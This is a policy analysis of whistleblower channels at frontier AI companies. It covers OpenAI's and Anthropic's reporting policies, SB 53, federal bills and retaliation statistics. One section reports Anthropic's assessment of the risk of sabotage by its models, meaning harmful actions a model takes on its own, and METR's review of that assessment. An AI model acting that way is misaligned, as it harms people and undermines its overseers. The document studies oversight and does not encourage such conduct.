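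Outside specialists contributed to the work and reviewed it. They included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who convened the group responsible for the international standard on internal whistleblowing, and Sonya Smallets, an employment lawyer in San Francisco. AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company before publishing.

AIWI found that OpenAI's revised policy "significantly or partially addressed" 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The three critical changes were a stronger role for Compliance, a separate category for safety concerns, and specific times for replying to reporters. AIWI described the first two as partial fixes, and its total of eight counts partial and complete fixes together.

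The improvement in response times is also smaller than AIWI's summary suggests. AIWI credits OpenAI with acknowledging reports within 2 business days and updating reporters within 30 days, but OpenAI makes those promises only for reports of Misconduct. Someone who raises an AI Safety Concern hears back once the review has ended, and OpenAI states no limit on how long the review can take.

OpenAI told AIWI that it had started revising the policy before receiving the assessment. AIWI's advice may have influenced the final text, but the eight improvements are not evidence that it did. AIWI did not publish an answer from OpenAI to its remaining objections. It described the assessment as preliminary and said it would ask the company about practices that the policy does not mention.

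AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies that could be compared, and Anthropic's covered only the RSP.

#### Legal's role and independence

AIWI's main structural objection to the 2024 policy was that the legal team controlled the process. Employees could take concerns to any company lawyer, and Legal answered questions about the policy. Compliance now coordinates the process, which partly resolves the problem, but employees can still report Misconduct to Legal, and a team called Security Legal is one of the teams that may lead an investigation.

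AIWI also could not tell how independent Compliance was from Legal, HR and executives. OpenAI does not say in the policy whom the head of Compliance reports to, who can dismiss that person or who sets the team's budget. These details matter more than the team's name. A compliance department that reports to the company's top lawyer may have the same incentives as Legal. If the head of Compliance regularly meets the Audit Committee without management present, that person can tell directors about pressure from management.

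Attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyers secret, can also limit who sees the results of an investigation. OpenAI does not rule out claiming privilege over discussions of a report, and AIWI warns that this could weaken a reporter's position in a later retaliation case. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to seek legal advice about a serious allegation, but it could separate that advice from the factual findings and agree to disclose the findings.

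#### Appeals

OpenAI provides no appeal for someone who disagrees with an outcome, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It warns that "not every concern may be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction." An employee could submit the concern again, but the same team would receive it.

Unlimited appeals would let anyone who lost a technical argument take it to the board. A narrower right would avoid most of that problem. For instance, the committee could hear an appeal only when a reporter claimed that OpenAI had broken a written safety commitment and that Compliance had closed the case without checking the relevant records. The committee could then tell Compliance to check them, without having to judge whether the launch was wise.

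AIWI's co-founder took a harsher view of OpenAI nine months later, after the company dismissed three safety researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argued that OpenAI policed its safety staff more strictly than its own behavior, and that under voluntary self-policing an AI company shares only what it wants to. The commentary's evidence concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not show that the January improvements to its written policy were illusory. But it makes AIWI's questions about independence more important, because a company can follow a reporting procedure exactly and still decide every disputed case in its own favor.

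### The policies compared with SB 53

The two companies' published policies match SB 53's rules on updates and board reporting only in part.

| SB 53 | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates to the reporter | Misconduct: one within 30 days, then the outcome. Safety concerns: only when the review ends | No schedule |
| Quarterly sharing of disclosures and responses with officers and directors | Not mentioned | Quarterly updates to the board on RSP reports |
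| No duty to share a disclosure with an officer or director whom it accuses | Conflict check before assigning a Misconduct report | A board member receives a report about the RSO |

OpenAI's 30-day update would satisfy SB 53's monthly requirement only for a short investigation. If a case took 100 days, the law would require updates at roughly 30, 60 and 90 days, but under its policy OpenAI could send one message in the first month and the next when the case closed.

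The gap is wider for safety concerns. SB 53 covers reports of a catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a law, and OpenAI would normally classify such a report as an AI Safety Concern. California law would then entitle the employee to monthly updates, but OpenAI promises none before the review ends. The act requires updates on the actions a company has taken in response, as well as on its investigation. OpenAI might still argue that a "review" is not an "investigation", but that argument looks weak because it doesn't address the updates on actions.

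Anthropic's quarterly updates come closer to what the statute requires, but they cover only reports about the RSP. SB 53 also requires a company to share reports about its separate compliance framework, and to share them with officers as well as directors. Since Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in other documents, one can infer little about its practice from the RSP's lack of a monthly schedule.

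AIWI listed four SB 53 duties that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly include, but said the company might be carrying them out in practice. The act does require two of them, quarterly reports to officers and directors and monthly updates. A third item, an annual notice to staff displayed "at all times", combines two alternatives in the act, a posted notice and a yearly written one. A company can use either without mentioning it in a reporting policy.

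AIWI's fourth item was a separate escalation process for misconduct by senior leaders, which the act does not expressly require. The act's exception for accused officers and directors applies only to the quarterly sharing of reports.

AIWI also thought OpenAI might be treating all employees as covered by the law, because OpenAI lets everyone use the anonymous channel. That is weak evidence, since the Integrity Line is older than SB 53 and OpenAI may have kept its existing rules.

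#### Omissions and violations

The law requires a company to send certain updates, but it doesn't require the company's public policy to mention them. OpenAI's Compliance staff may have an internal checklist that includes writing to every reporter each month, and the board may receive a full file every quarter. Neither company's policy shows that it has failed to do these things.

A reporter can log in to the reporting platform to see whether a required monthly update has arrived. Six weeks of silence after a report that SB 53 covers would be good evidence of a violation, and the reporter could take it to the Attorney General. But a reporter cannot see whether the company passed the disclosure to its directors. Only the company's leaders and the staff who prepare board papers would normally know.

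Leaving the monthly update rule out of a policy can cause harm even when the company follows the law. An employee who reads OpenAI's policy and hears nothing for two months might assume that this is normal for a safety concern, when knowing the rule would have told them that something had gone wrong. OpenAI could easily prevent this confusion by adding a sentence on monthly updates to its policy.

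### A complaint about the chief executive

Suppose an employee has evidence that the chief executive told staff to leave a failed safety test out of a published report. Nearly everyone who could investigate works for the chief executive.

At OpenAI, this would probably count as Misconduct, because the company may have made a false statement about its compliance with its safety framework. The Compliance team would open the report and check for conflicts of interest. But reassigning the case to another team would not remove the conflict, since the chief executive runs the company and all the investigation teams named in the policy are part of it. The final steps do not fit this case either, because an investigator is supposed to agree on the outcome with an appropriate manager, and a chief executive has no manager except the board.

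A report accusing the chief executive would naturally go to the Audit Committee, which could hire an outside law firm. OpenAI's board used one to review its November 2023 removal of Sam Altman. However, OpenAI does not promise that the committee will hear about every such report, so the employee would have to rely on Compliance to forward it.

If Compliance classified the report as a safety concern, it could instead send the report to the Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member when the board created the committee in May 2024 but left that September, which makes the committee a more credible recipient for a complaint about him, though Compliance would again decide whether to involve it.

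Anthropic guarantees that a board member will receive a report about the RSO, but makes no such promise in the RSP for reports about the chief executive. Its other safeguard is an executive who does not answer to the RSO but could still answer to the chief executive.

Even a guarantee that reports reach a board member would not settle which member receives them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as a director and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. A complaint about one sent to the other would reach a director, but few employees would consider that director impartial. The RSO would not be a neutral alternative if Kaplan still holds the post. He and the two Amodeis are among the seven co-founders who, through a company they own, together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.

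Anthropic has directors who are better placed to hear such a complaint. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' votes do not control those seats. A director elected by the trust would not depend on the chief executive for the seat and could ask the board to hire outside investigators.

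The quarterly update creates another risk because it goes to the board, which includes the chief executive. If he is the accused, SB 53 allows Anthropic to withhold the update from him but does not require it to. If he received it during the investigation, he could learn what investigators were looking for and perhaps guess who had reported him.

If a developer lists its shares on a stock exchange, employees may also be able to report to its audit committee. By late October 2026, Anthropic had applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, whose rules require independent directors on that committee. An employee could use the committee's anonymous complaints procedure to report a hidden test result only if the result also affected the company's accounting or audits.

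Either company could close most of this gap by adding an option for complaints about the chief executive to its reporting form. The platform would send those reports to a named director who is not an executive or a relative of one, without internal staff seeing them first. The director would need a budget for lawyers and technical experts, because most board members could not tell from evaluation logs whether someone had hidden a failure.

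The company would still be investigating itself, and the Right to Warn signers wanted an independent outside organization to receive reports as well. Neither company offers that through its internal channel. An employee with evidence against a chief executive can report it to the California Attorney General instead, and OpenAI's policy expressly allows staff to do this without telling the company first.

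## What protects a reporter who is identified

If a company works out who wrote an anonymous report, the company's own promise, California law and federal law may each protect the reporter from retaliation. Retaliation is harmful treatment of a worker for raising a concern. Companies' promises cover many kinds of report but are hard to enforce. Federal law protects few reports about AI safety, so most staff in California depend on state law.

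### The companies' promises

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action against people because they used its reporting policy, or any action meant to discourage people from raising good-faith concerns. Its examples include trying to fire someone, demoting them, reducing their responsibilities and harassing them. A pattern of deliberately isolating someone also counts. OpenAI extends its protection from retaliation to people who help a colleague report, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct. Anyone who retaliates may face discipline, up to the loss of their job or contract.

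OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management." The company needs some exception like this, or an employee could file a report to avoid a deserved bad review. But a bad review is an easy way to punish someone for reporting. If an engineer with three years of good reviews gets a poor one a month after reporting a skipped test, the manager can call it performance management.

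In version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic promises to "protect reporters from retaliation" but does not define retaliation or set a punishment for it. According to AIWI, Anthropic's separate noncompliance policy goes further and describes internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. Breaking the RSP is not in itself illegal, and if no statute protects the report, the reporter has only the company's promise.

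A promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce because most American employees work "at will," so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim those rights. At-will disclaimers are standard at US technology companies.

California courts sometimes infer a contract from a company's policies and past practice. But in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the state's supreme court observed that courts generally do not let an implied promise override a signed at-will agreement. A dismissed reporter who sued OpenAI over its policy might therefore lose because of their employment contract. The policy could still help in a lawsuit under a statute, where a company's failure to follow its own rules can be evidence of its motive.

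### California law

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of law. They can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The section also applies when an employer wrongly believes that someone made a report. If a company guessed that an employee who had objected to skipping a test was the anonymous reporter and fired them, it could be liable even if a colleague had written the report.

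Before 2026, this law did little for AI safety staff because most of the dangers that worried them did not involve breaking the law. SB 53 made it more useful by creating new legal duties. LawAI explains that all employees are now protected when they report that a developer has broken its safety framework, made a false statement about it or failed to report a critical safety incident.

Section 1107.1 also protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken a law. Other employees have no equivalent protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

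The section's text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) may contain a drafting error. It protects internal reports to a person with authority over the reporter, or to another *covered employee* with authority to investigate. A compliance officer who opens anonymous reports may have no authority over the reporter and may not be a covered employee. Read literally, the section might not ban retaliation for a report made through the channel it requires. A court would probably avoid that result, since the act calls for a liberal interpretation, but the legislature could remove the doubt by deleting the word "covered."

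#### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues under section 1107.1 must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The report does not have to be the main reason. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose a company fires a researcher two weeks after identifying her as the author of a report, and says that she broke its information-security rules. She could point to the timing and to colleagues who broke the same rules and kept their jobs. The company would need strong evidence that it would have fired her anyway. (OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing three safety researchers in 2026, while they deny sharing confidential information outside the company, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers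 and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.)

Section 1102.6 sets the same two steps for claims under the older law. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that employees who bring these claims do not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false.

Anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove, because the reporter has to show that the company knew or suspected who wrote the report, and a manager can deny both. An employee who expects retaliation could give their name to the Compliance team, which would create a record that the company knew. But this would turn an anonymous report into a confidential one, and the employee could not undo it.

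#### Court orders, damages and penalties

A retaliation case can take years, so section 1107.1 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, such as one giving a dismissed engineer their job back. The employee has to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the company's action would deter other employees from asserting their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

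Employees who win can recover damages for the harm they suffered, and the court may also award attorney's fees, according to the National Law Review's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). They can combine these remedies with others under California law, including a common-law claim for a firing that violates public policy, which can bring punitive damages.

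The fines are much less of a threat than lawsuits. The maximum under section 1102.5 is $10,000 per violation, and LawAI criticizes SB 53 for leaving it unchanged. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million cover breaches of its transparency rules, not retaliation. A lawsuit by a highly paid researcher could cost a company far more than $10,000, and LawAI accepts that such lawsuits could deter retaliation.

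#### An honest but poorly supported suspicion

Under SB 53, a good-faith belief is enough to use the anonymous channel, but protection from retaliation requires *reasonable cause*. LawAI found this gap, which matters most once a company has identified the reporter.

Suppose an engineer hears from a friend on another team that nobody ran a required biosecurity test. The engineer believes the friend and files an anonymous report without checking. The test did take place, and the company identifies the engineer and demotes them.

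The engineer was entitled to use the channel because the belief was sincere. But a court might find that one unverified remark was not reasonable cause, in which case neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5, which has the same test, would protect the engineer. OpenAI's promise has a similar limit. Anthropic's promise in the RSP would cover the engineer, who might be unable to enforce it.

The outcome would probably be different if the engineer had looked for the test results, found an empty folder, and asked the responsible team but received no reply. That would be a reasonable basis for the report even if the results later turned up elsewhere. LawAI considers reasonable cause a whistleblower-friendly standard, and employees do not have to be right to meet it.

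The gap therefore mainly affects people who report rumors and hunches. That is still a problem, because a company can often check a rumor about a missing test in an afternoon, and it is better for staff to report one than wait for proof. The legislature could protect all good-faith internal reports and keep the stricter test for reports to outsiders. Some employees might then file weak reports to make themselves harder to fire, but they would be protected only if they believed what they wrote, and the company could still fire them for unrelated reasons.

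Until the law changes, reporters should keep a dated note of what they saw and why it worried them. This is especially important for someone who leaves details out of a report to stay anonymous, because they may later have to show they had a good basis for reporting. The note should not contain restricted material, because copying it could give the company a separate reason to discipline them.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

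SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect employees but not independent contractors. LawAI considers this a serious limitation because AI developers often use contractors to test their models' safety. OpenAI's policy does cover contractors, though it is unclear whether they could enforce it.

Some contractors may legally be employees. For most purposes under the Labor Code, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade. A person who tests models full-time for one AI developer could argue that the company cannot meet all three conditions, although the law has many exceptions. A worker hired through an agency might also argue that the developer and the agency jointly employ them.

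These arguments are less likely to help the staff of an independent evaluation organization, because the developer does not employ them. The developer can retaliate without firing anyone by ending the organization's access to new models. LawAI says that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers when they make reports or take part in government investigations.

SB 53's protections do not extend to employees' families. LawAI notes that many couples in the San Francisco Bay Area both work in AI, so an employee may worry that a report will harm their partner's career. Section 1102.5 partly fills this gap by forbidding employers to retaliate against an employee because a family member made, or is thought to have made, a report that the section protects. The section protects reports of legal violations but not reports of dangers that break no law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects relatives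 who could suffer retaliation in a work-related context.

### Federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of serious public dangers but protects only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. The laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. An employee who reports a dangerous but lawful AI model usually has no federal protection, whether the report goes to a manager or a regulator.

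#### Digital Realty v. Somers

Even in securities law, an internal report may not be enough to protect an employee from retaliation. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said it fired him after he told senior management about suspected securities violations. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law that bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but he had not contacted the SEC.

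The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who meet this definition. Somers had reported only to his company, so the ban did not cover him.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports of securities fraud, mainly at companies with publicly traded shares. But an employee has to file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, which the plaintiff in Digital Realty Trust v. Somers had not done. Dodd-Frank gives employees more time to act, lets them sue directly in federal court and offers double back pay.

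An employee who has already written to the SEC has Dodd-Frank protection even if the company punishes them for a separate internal report. The order of the two reports therefore matters to someone who believes, for example, that a developer deceived investors about a failed safety test. Dodd-Frank does not apply to concerns unrelated to securities law.

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would create the first federal protection specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and independent contractors, including former ones, who report any of the following:

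- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The worker would need a reasonable belief and could report to Congress, a regulator or someone inside the company with authority to act. There is no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

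The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require a worker to complain to the Labor Department first. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The company could not use a contract to make workers waive these rights or to force the dispute into arbitration.

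The bill gives workers up to six years to sue, but they may have only 90 days to take the first step, which is filing a complaint with the Labor Department. For these complaints, the bill adopts the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that has a 90-day filing deadline.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill of that name but want several changes. They are most concerned about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond," which they say no other federal whistleblower law uses. A worker might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and the company could cite almost any response in its defense. The phrase could be particularly unhelpful for internal reports, because the first person to report a danger may be telling the company something it does not know and has not yet had a chance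 to respond to.

The bill also leaves out violations of state law. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have federal protection only if the breach also violated federal law or involved a serious danger that the company had mishandled. The table compares the bill with California law, assuming that the reporter has reasonable cause.

| Report | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Federal bill |
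|---|---|---|---|
| A covered employee reports a breach of the company's SB 53 framework | Protected | Protected | Usually not protected |
| A covered employee reports a lawful catastrophic danger | Not protected | Protected | Protected if the company responded inadequately |
| Another employee reports a lawful catastrophic danger | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if the company responded inadequately |
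| An independent contractor reports a lawful catastrophic danger | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if the company responded inadequately |
| An outside evaluator's employee reports a lawful catastrophic danger | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |

Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone with access to a company's non-public AI systems under a written agreement, which would include many evaluators. They also want the bill to cover equity, because courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested shares, which could be a large part of an AI researcher's pay. They propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $5 million, or 500 times California's maximum.

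The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The full Senate still had to act. A draft of a broader AI law, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

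### The retaliation statistics

Two widely quoted figures make internal reporting look dangerous. In December 2025, AIWI wrote that people who had first reported internally accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC. A month later, AIWI wrote that they accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, citing research by "Kohn et al."

Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, leads the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit that advises against using internal channels. The two figures may come from the same research or from separate counts, and AIWI doesn't give the number of cases or the period for either. The 95% figure is particularly hard to interpret because the SEC has brought few retaliation cases of its own, and most employees take their claims to the Labor Department or the courts.

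Both figures count only people who suffered retaliation or claimed to have suffered it. Even if the figures are correct, one cannot work out the risk of reporting internally without also knowing how many people did so and were not harmed.

Suppose 1,000 employees report internally and 50 go directly to a regulator. If 19 of the first group and one of the second suffer retaliation, internal reporters account for 95% of the cases, but their risk is 1.9%, compared with 2% for the others. If instead 100 people report internally and 100 go to a regulator, with the same number of cases in each group, internal reporters still account for 95% of the cases, but their risk is 19%, compared with 1% for the others.

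AIWI's other figure, that 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 involved people who had reported internally first, can't fill this gap. It omits everyone whose company fixed the problem or who gave up after reporting it internally, and there could be many such people. Applying the 75% to *all* reporters would therefore give an unreliable estimate, that those who reported internally first faced about 6.3 times the risk of those who went straight to the SEC ((0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25)).

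Internal reporting may still be riskier, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about, and a person who goes to a regulator may stay unknown to the company for months. This added risk is smaller for an anonymous internal report than for a conversation with a manager. Neither figure separates these two kinds of internal report, so both are weak evidence about the risk of using an anonymous channel.

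### Whether to report internally first

The National Whistleblower Center's advice has a better argument behind it than the statistics. It tells insiders to be especially wary when a company's legal department handles reports, because company lawyers have no duty to pass complaints to the government. An internal report can also give the people responsible for the violation time to hide evidence or work out who reported them.

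This advice suits securities fraud better than AI safety. The SEC can investigate fraud and pay whistleblowers, and Dodd-Frank protects them only after they have contacted the SEC. An employee worried about a dangerous model has no equivalent agency to contact. LawAI notes that the California Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If the company plans to release the model within days, its executives may be the only people who can stop it in time.

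The internal channel may also hide the reporter's name better than a report to the state would. LawAI criticizes California for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality for SB 53 reports to the state, although the state's older hotline law requires confidentiality during the initial review of a call. AIWI repeats the Center's warning but argues that well-designed internal systems reduce misconduct and catch problems before they become crises.

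A covered employee at a large California developer can often reasonably try the internal channel first. Section 1107.1 was written to protect internal reports and reports to the Attorney General, and the employee can go to the Attorney General later if the monthly updates show no progress. The case for going outside first is stronger if senior executives are implicated or someone might destroy the evidence. An employee who suspects securities fraud should contact the SEC before reporting internally.

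AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising any high-stakes concern. Legal advice is most useful before the first report, when the employee can still choose who receives it and whether to give their name.

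## Whether the channels are used and whether they work

The case for reporting internally first depends on the company doing something useful with the report. Outsiders have almost no way to check whether it does. No frontier AI developer appears to publish how many anonymous reports it receives or how the cases end. The only usage figure from any of them seems to come from one answer Anthropic gave an outside reviewer in 2025.

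### Anthropic's answer to METR

In 2025 Anthropic concluded in a report that the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and asked whether any whistleblowing had occurred concerning it or the documents it relied on. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "related to sabotage risks or mitigations."

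That qualification excludes most of what an employee could report. A complaint about a late document, a breach of a law unrelated to the RSP, or weak safeguards against biological weapons would not count. Anthropic could have received a dozen such complaints and still have answered truthfully. Anthropic also gave no starting date for the period its answer covered, although the reporting process had existed for only about a year and a half.

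The answer also leaves out concerns that staff raised in other ways. In 2024 an Anthropic employee wrote that colleagues occasionally posted questions about RSP compliance in the company's chat channels. A question settled there would never have become a report.

METR does not describe any attempt to verify the answer, and another part of the same review shows why verification matters. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic investigated only after METR asked for details, and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The first answer may have been an honest mistake. METR also wanted to interview staff to check Anthropic's statements about the model, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.

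Newer figures are hard to find. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later model Claude Opus 4.6, but the published review does not mention noncompliance reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, and gave all nine companies it graded 0 out of 10 for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

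### Why a count of zero is ambiguous

A company may receive no reports because it has followed its rules, because nobody noticed a breach, or because the people who noticed one raised it elsewhere or said nothing.

Suppose five people know of a breach, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In general, if *n* people know and each independently reports with probability *p*, the chance of no report is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the same 10% rate, the chance falls to about 12% if 20 people know of the breach, or if there are four separate breaches, each known to a different five people. A long period without reports is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent breaches, but weak evidence against a single breach known to a small team.

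A count of zero reports is more reassuring when staff are more willing to report. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a breach known to five people has occurred, and then learns that the company received no reports. The table shows the probability the outsider should then assign to the breach, assuming that nobody files a report when there is no breach.

| Each person's chance of reporting a breach | Chance of no report if there was a breach | Chance that there was a breach, given no report |
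|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | Under 1% |

Receiving no reports almost rules out a breach at a company where half of the people who knew of one would report it, but makes a breach only slightly less likely at a company where a tenth would.

These figures may be too optimistic because colleagues do not decide independently. Five people on one team have the same manager and have heard the same stories about earlier reporters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five distrust the channel and would never use it, and a 50% chance that each would report with probability 20%. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 10%, but the chance that nobody reports rises from 59% to about 66%. Each person may also assume that one of the others has already reported the problem.

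Staff also cannot report a problem they do not know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap existed when Anthropic gave METR its answer, but that answer would not have covered a report about it. It is unclear whether any employee knew of the gap or reported it.

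Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms through a tip from outside the company. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for using models through software, and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the access stayed open for several weeks, but that Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The delay came from a lack of information, and an internal channel could have shortened it only if someone who knew about the misuse had been able and willing to report it. This is another reason to open channels to contractors.

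### Publishing a policy and publishing results

AIWI built its Publish Your Policies campaign around the difference between a company's rules for handling reports and evidence that the rules work. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, sets out three levels of transparency:

- **Level 0:** the company says that it has a policy, makes a general promise not to retaliate, and gives contact details.
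- **Level 1:** the company publishes the policy itself, including who can report, what they can report, who investigates, how long it takes and which outside authorities staff can approach.
- **Level 2:** the company publishes evidence about outcomes and about how it has improved the system.

AIWI asks every AI company to reach at least Level 1. OpenAI has done so, and so has Anthropic for reports about the RSP. The campaign rates none of the six developers it follows at Level 2. The ratings cover only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures even if they showed that its reporters were unhappy and had suffered retaliation.

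Anthropic has come closest to promising the second kind of transparency. In the reporting policy it published in December 2025, it committed to "measure and verify compliance to this policy" through continuous monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to make such a commitment publicly, but had no details of what the company would measure. Anthropic did not promise to publish the results.

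The table lists figures that would help outsiders judge a channel. Most come from lists of measures suggested by AIWI and the Future of Life Institute.

| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, by subject | Whether staff use the channel, and for what | An increase could come from more misconduct or from more trust |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | How safe staff feel giving their names | A fall could mean that staff no longer believe in the anonymity |
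| Time taken to reply and close cases | Whether reports stall | Investigators can close a case quickly by doing little |
| Share of reports upheld, and what changed | Whether reports lead to action | The company decides which reports to uphold |
| Retaliation complaints, and reporters who later left | What happens to people who report | The company cannot track people who stay anonymous |
| Reporters' satisfaction, and appeals | Whether the process seems fair | People whose allegations fail may be unhappy with a fair process |
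| Staff awareness and trust, from anonymous surveys | Whether a low count comes from silence | Staff may not trust the survey either |

Outsiders can't judge whether a channel works from any single figure in the table. Zero reports would be a good sign if a survey found that 90% of staff knew about the channel and said they would use it. If only 30% knew about it, outsiders could learn very little from the same count.

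Collecting the basic figures should take large developers little extra work, because they already have to compile their cases for the quarterly updates that SB 53 requires. Publishing such figures is also common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, usually in their annual reports.

AI developers have a better reason than most companies to be careful about the details they publish on reports. If Anthropic announced that it had received one report that year, about a missing biological evaluation, colleagues might guess who had written it. A company could avoid this by combining several years of reports, publishing ranges such as "one to five," or using broad categories. The figures would be less precise, but outsiders could still learn whether staff used the channel.

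### What other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's index contains the most recent comparison of developers' channels. The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protections for reporters, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. It then averaged across the groups to get an overall score. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave no points where it had no information.

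| Company | What the public can read | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its policy on RSP noncompliance | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Its Raising Concerns Policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A brief statement about whistleblower protections | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A brief statement that a policy and an anonymous channel exist | 0.5 |
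| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing found | 0.0 |

#### Google DeepMind

In the survey for the index's previous edition, Google DeepMind said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, updates reporters within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It said reporters may go to its leadership or to a regulator if it misses a deadline. It also told the Future of Life Institute that the team handling reports includes AI experts and can hire outside ones without management's approval. If these answers are accurate, the procedure is better on paper than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. In 2026 the company said nothing had changed.

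Outsiders cannot compare those answers with the private policies they are based on. AIWI cites a much less favorable assessment, an evaluation of reporting systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three.

#### Meta

Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to staff but not to the public. Its other policies link to a public reporting site. In its 2026 survey answers, Meta said it was developing further procedures for reporting breaches of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, its published safety policy, and for reporting specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and all the reports would eventually go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

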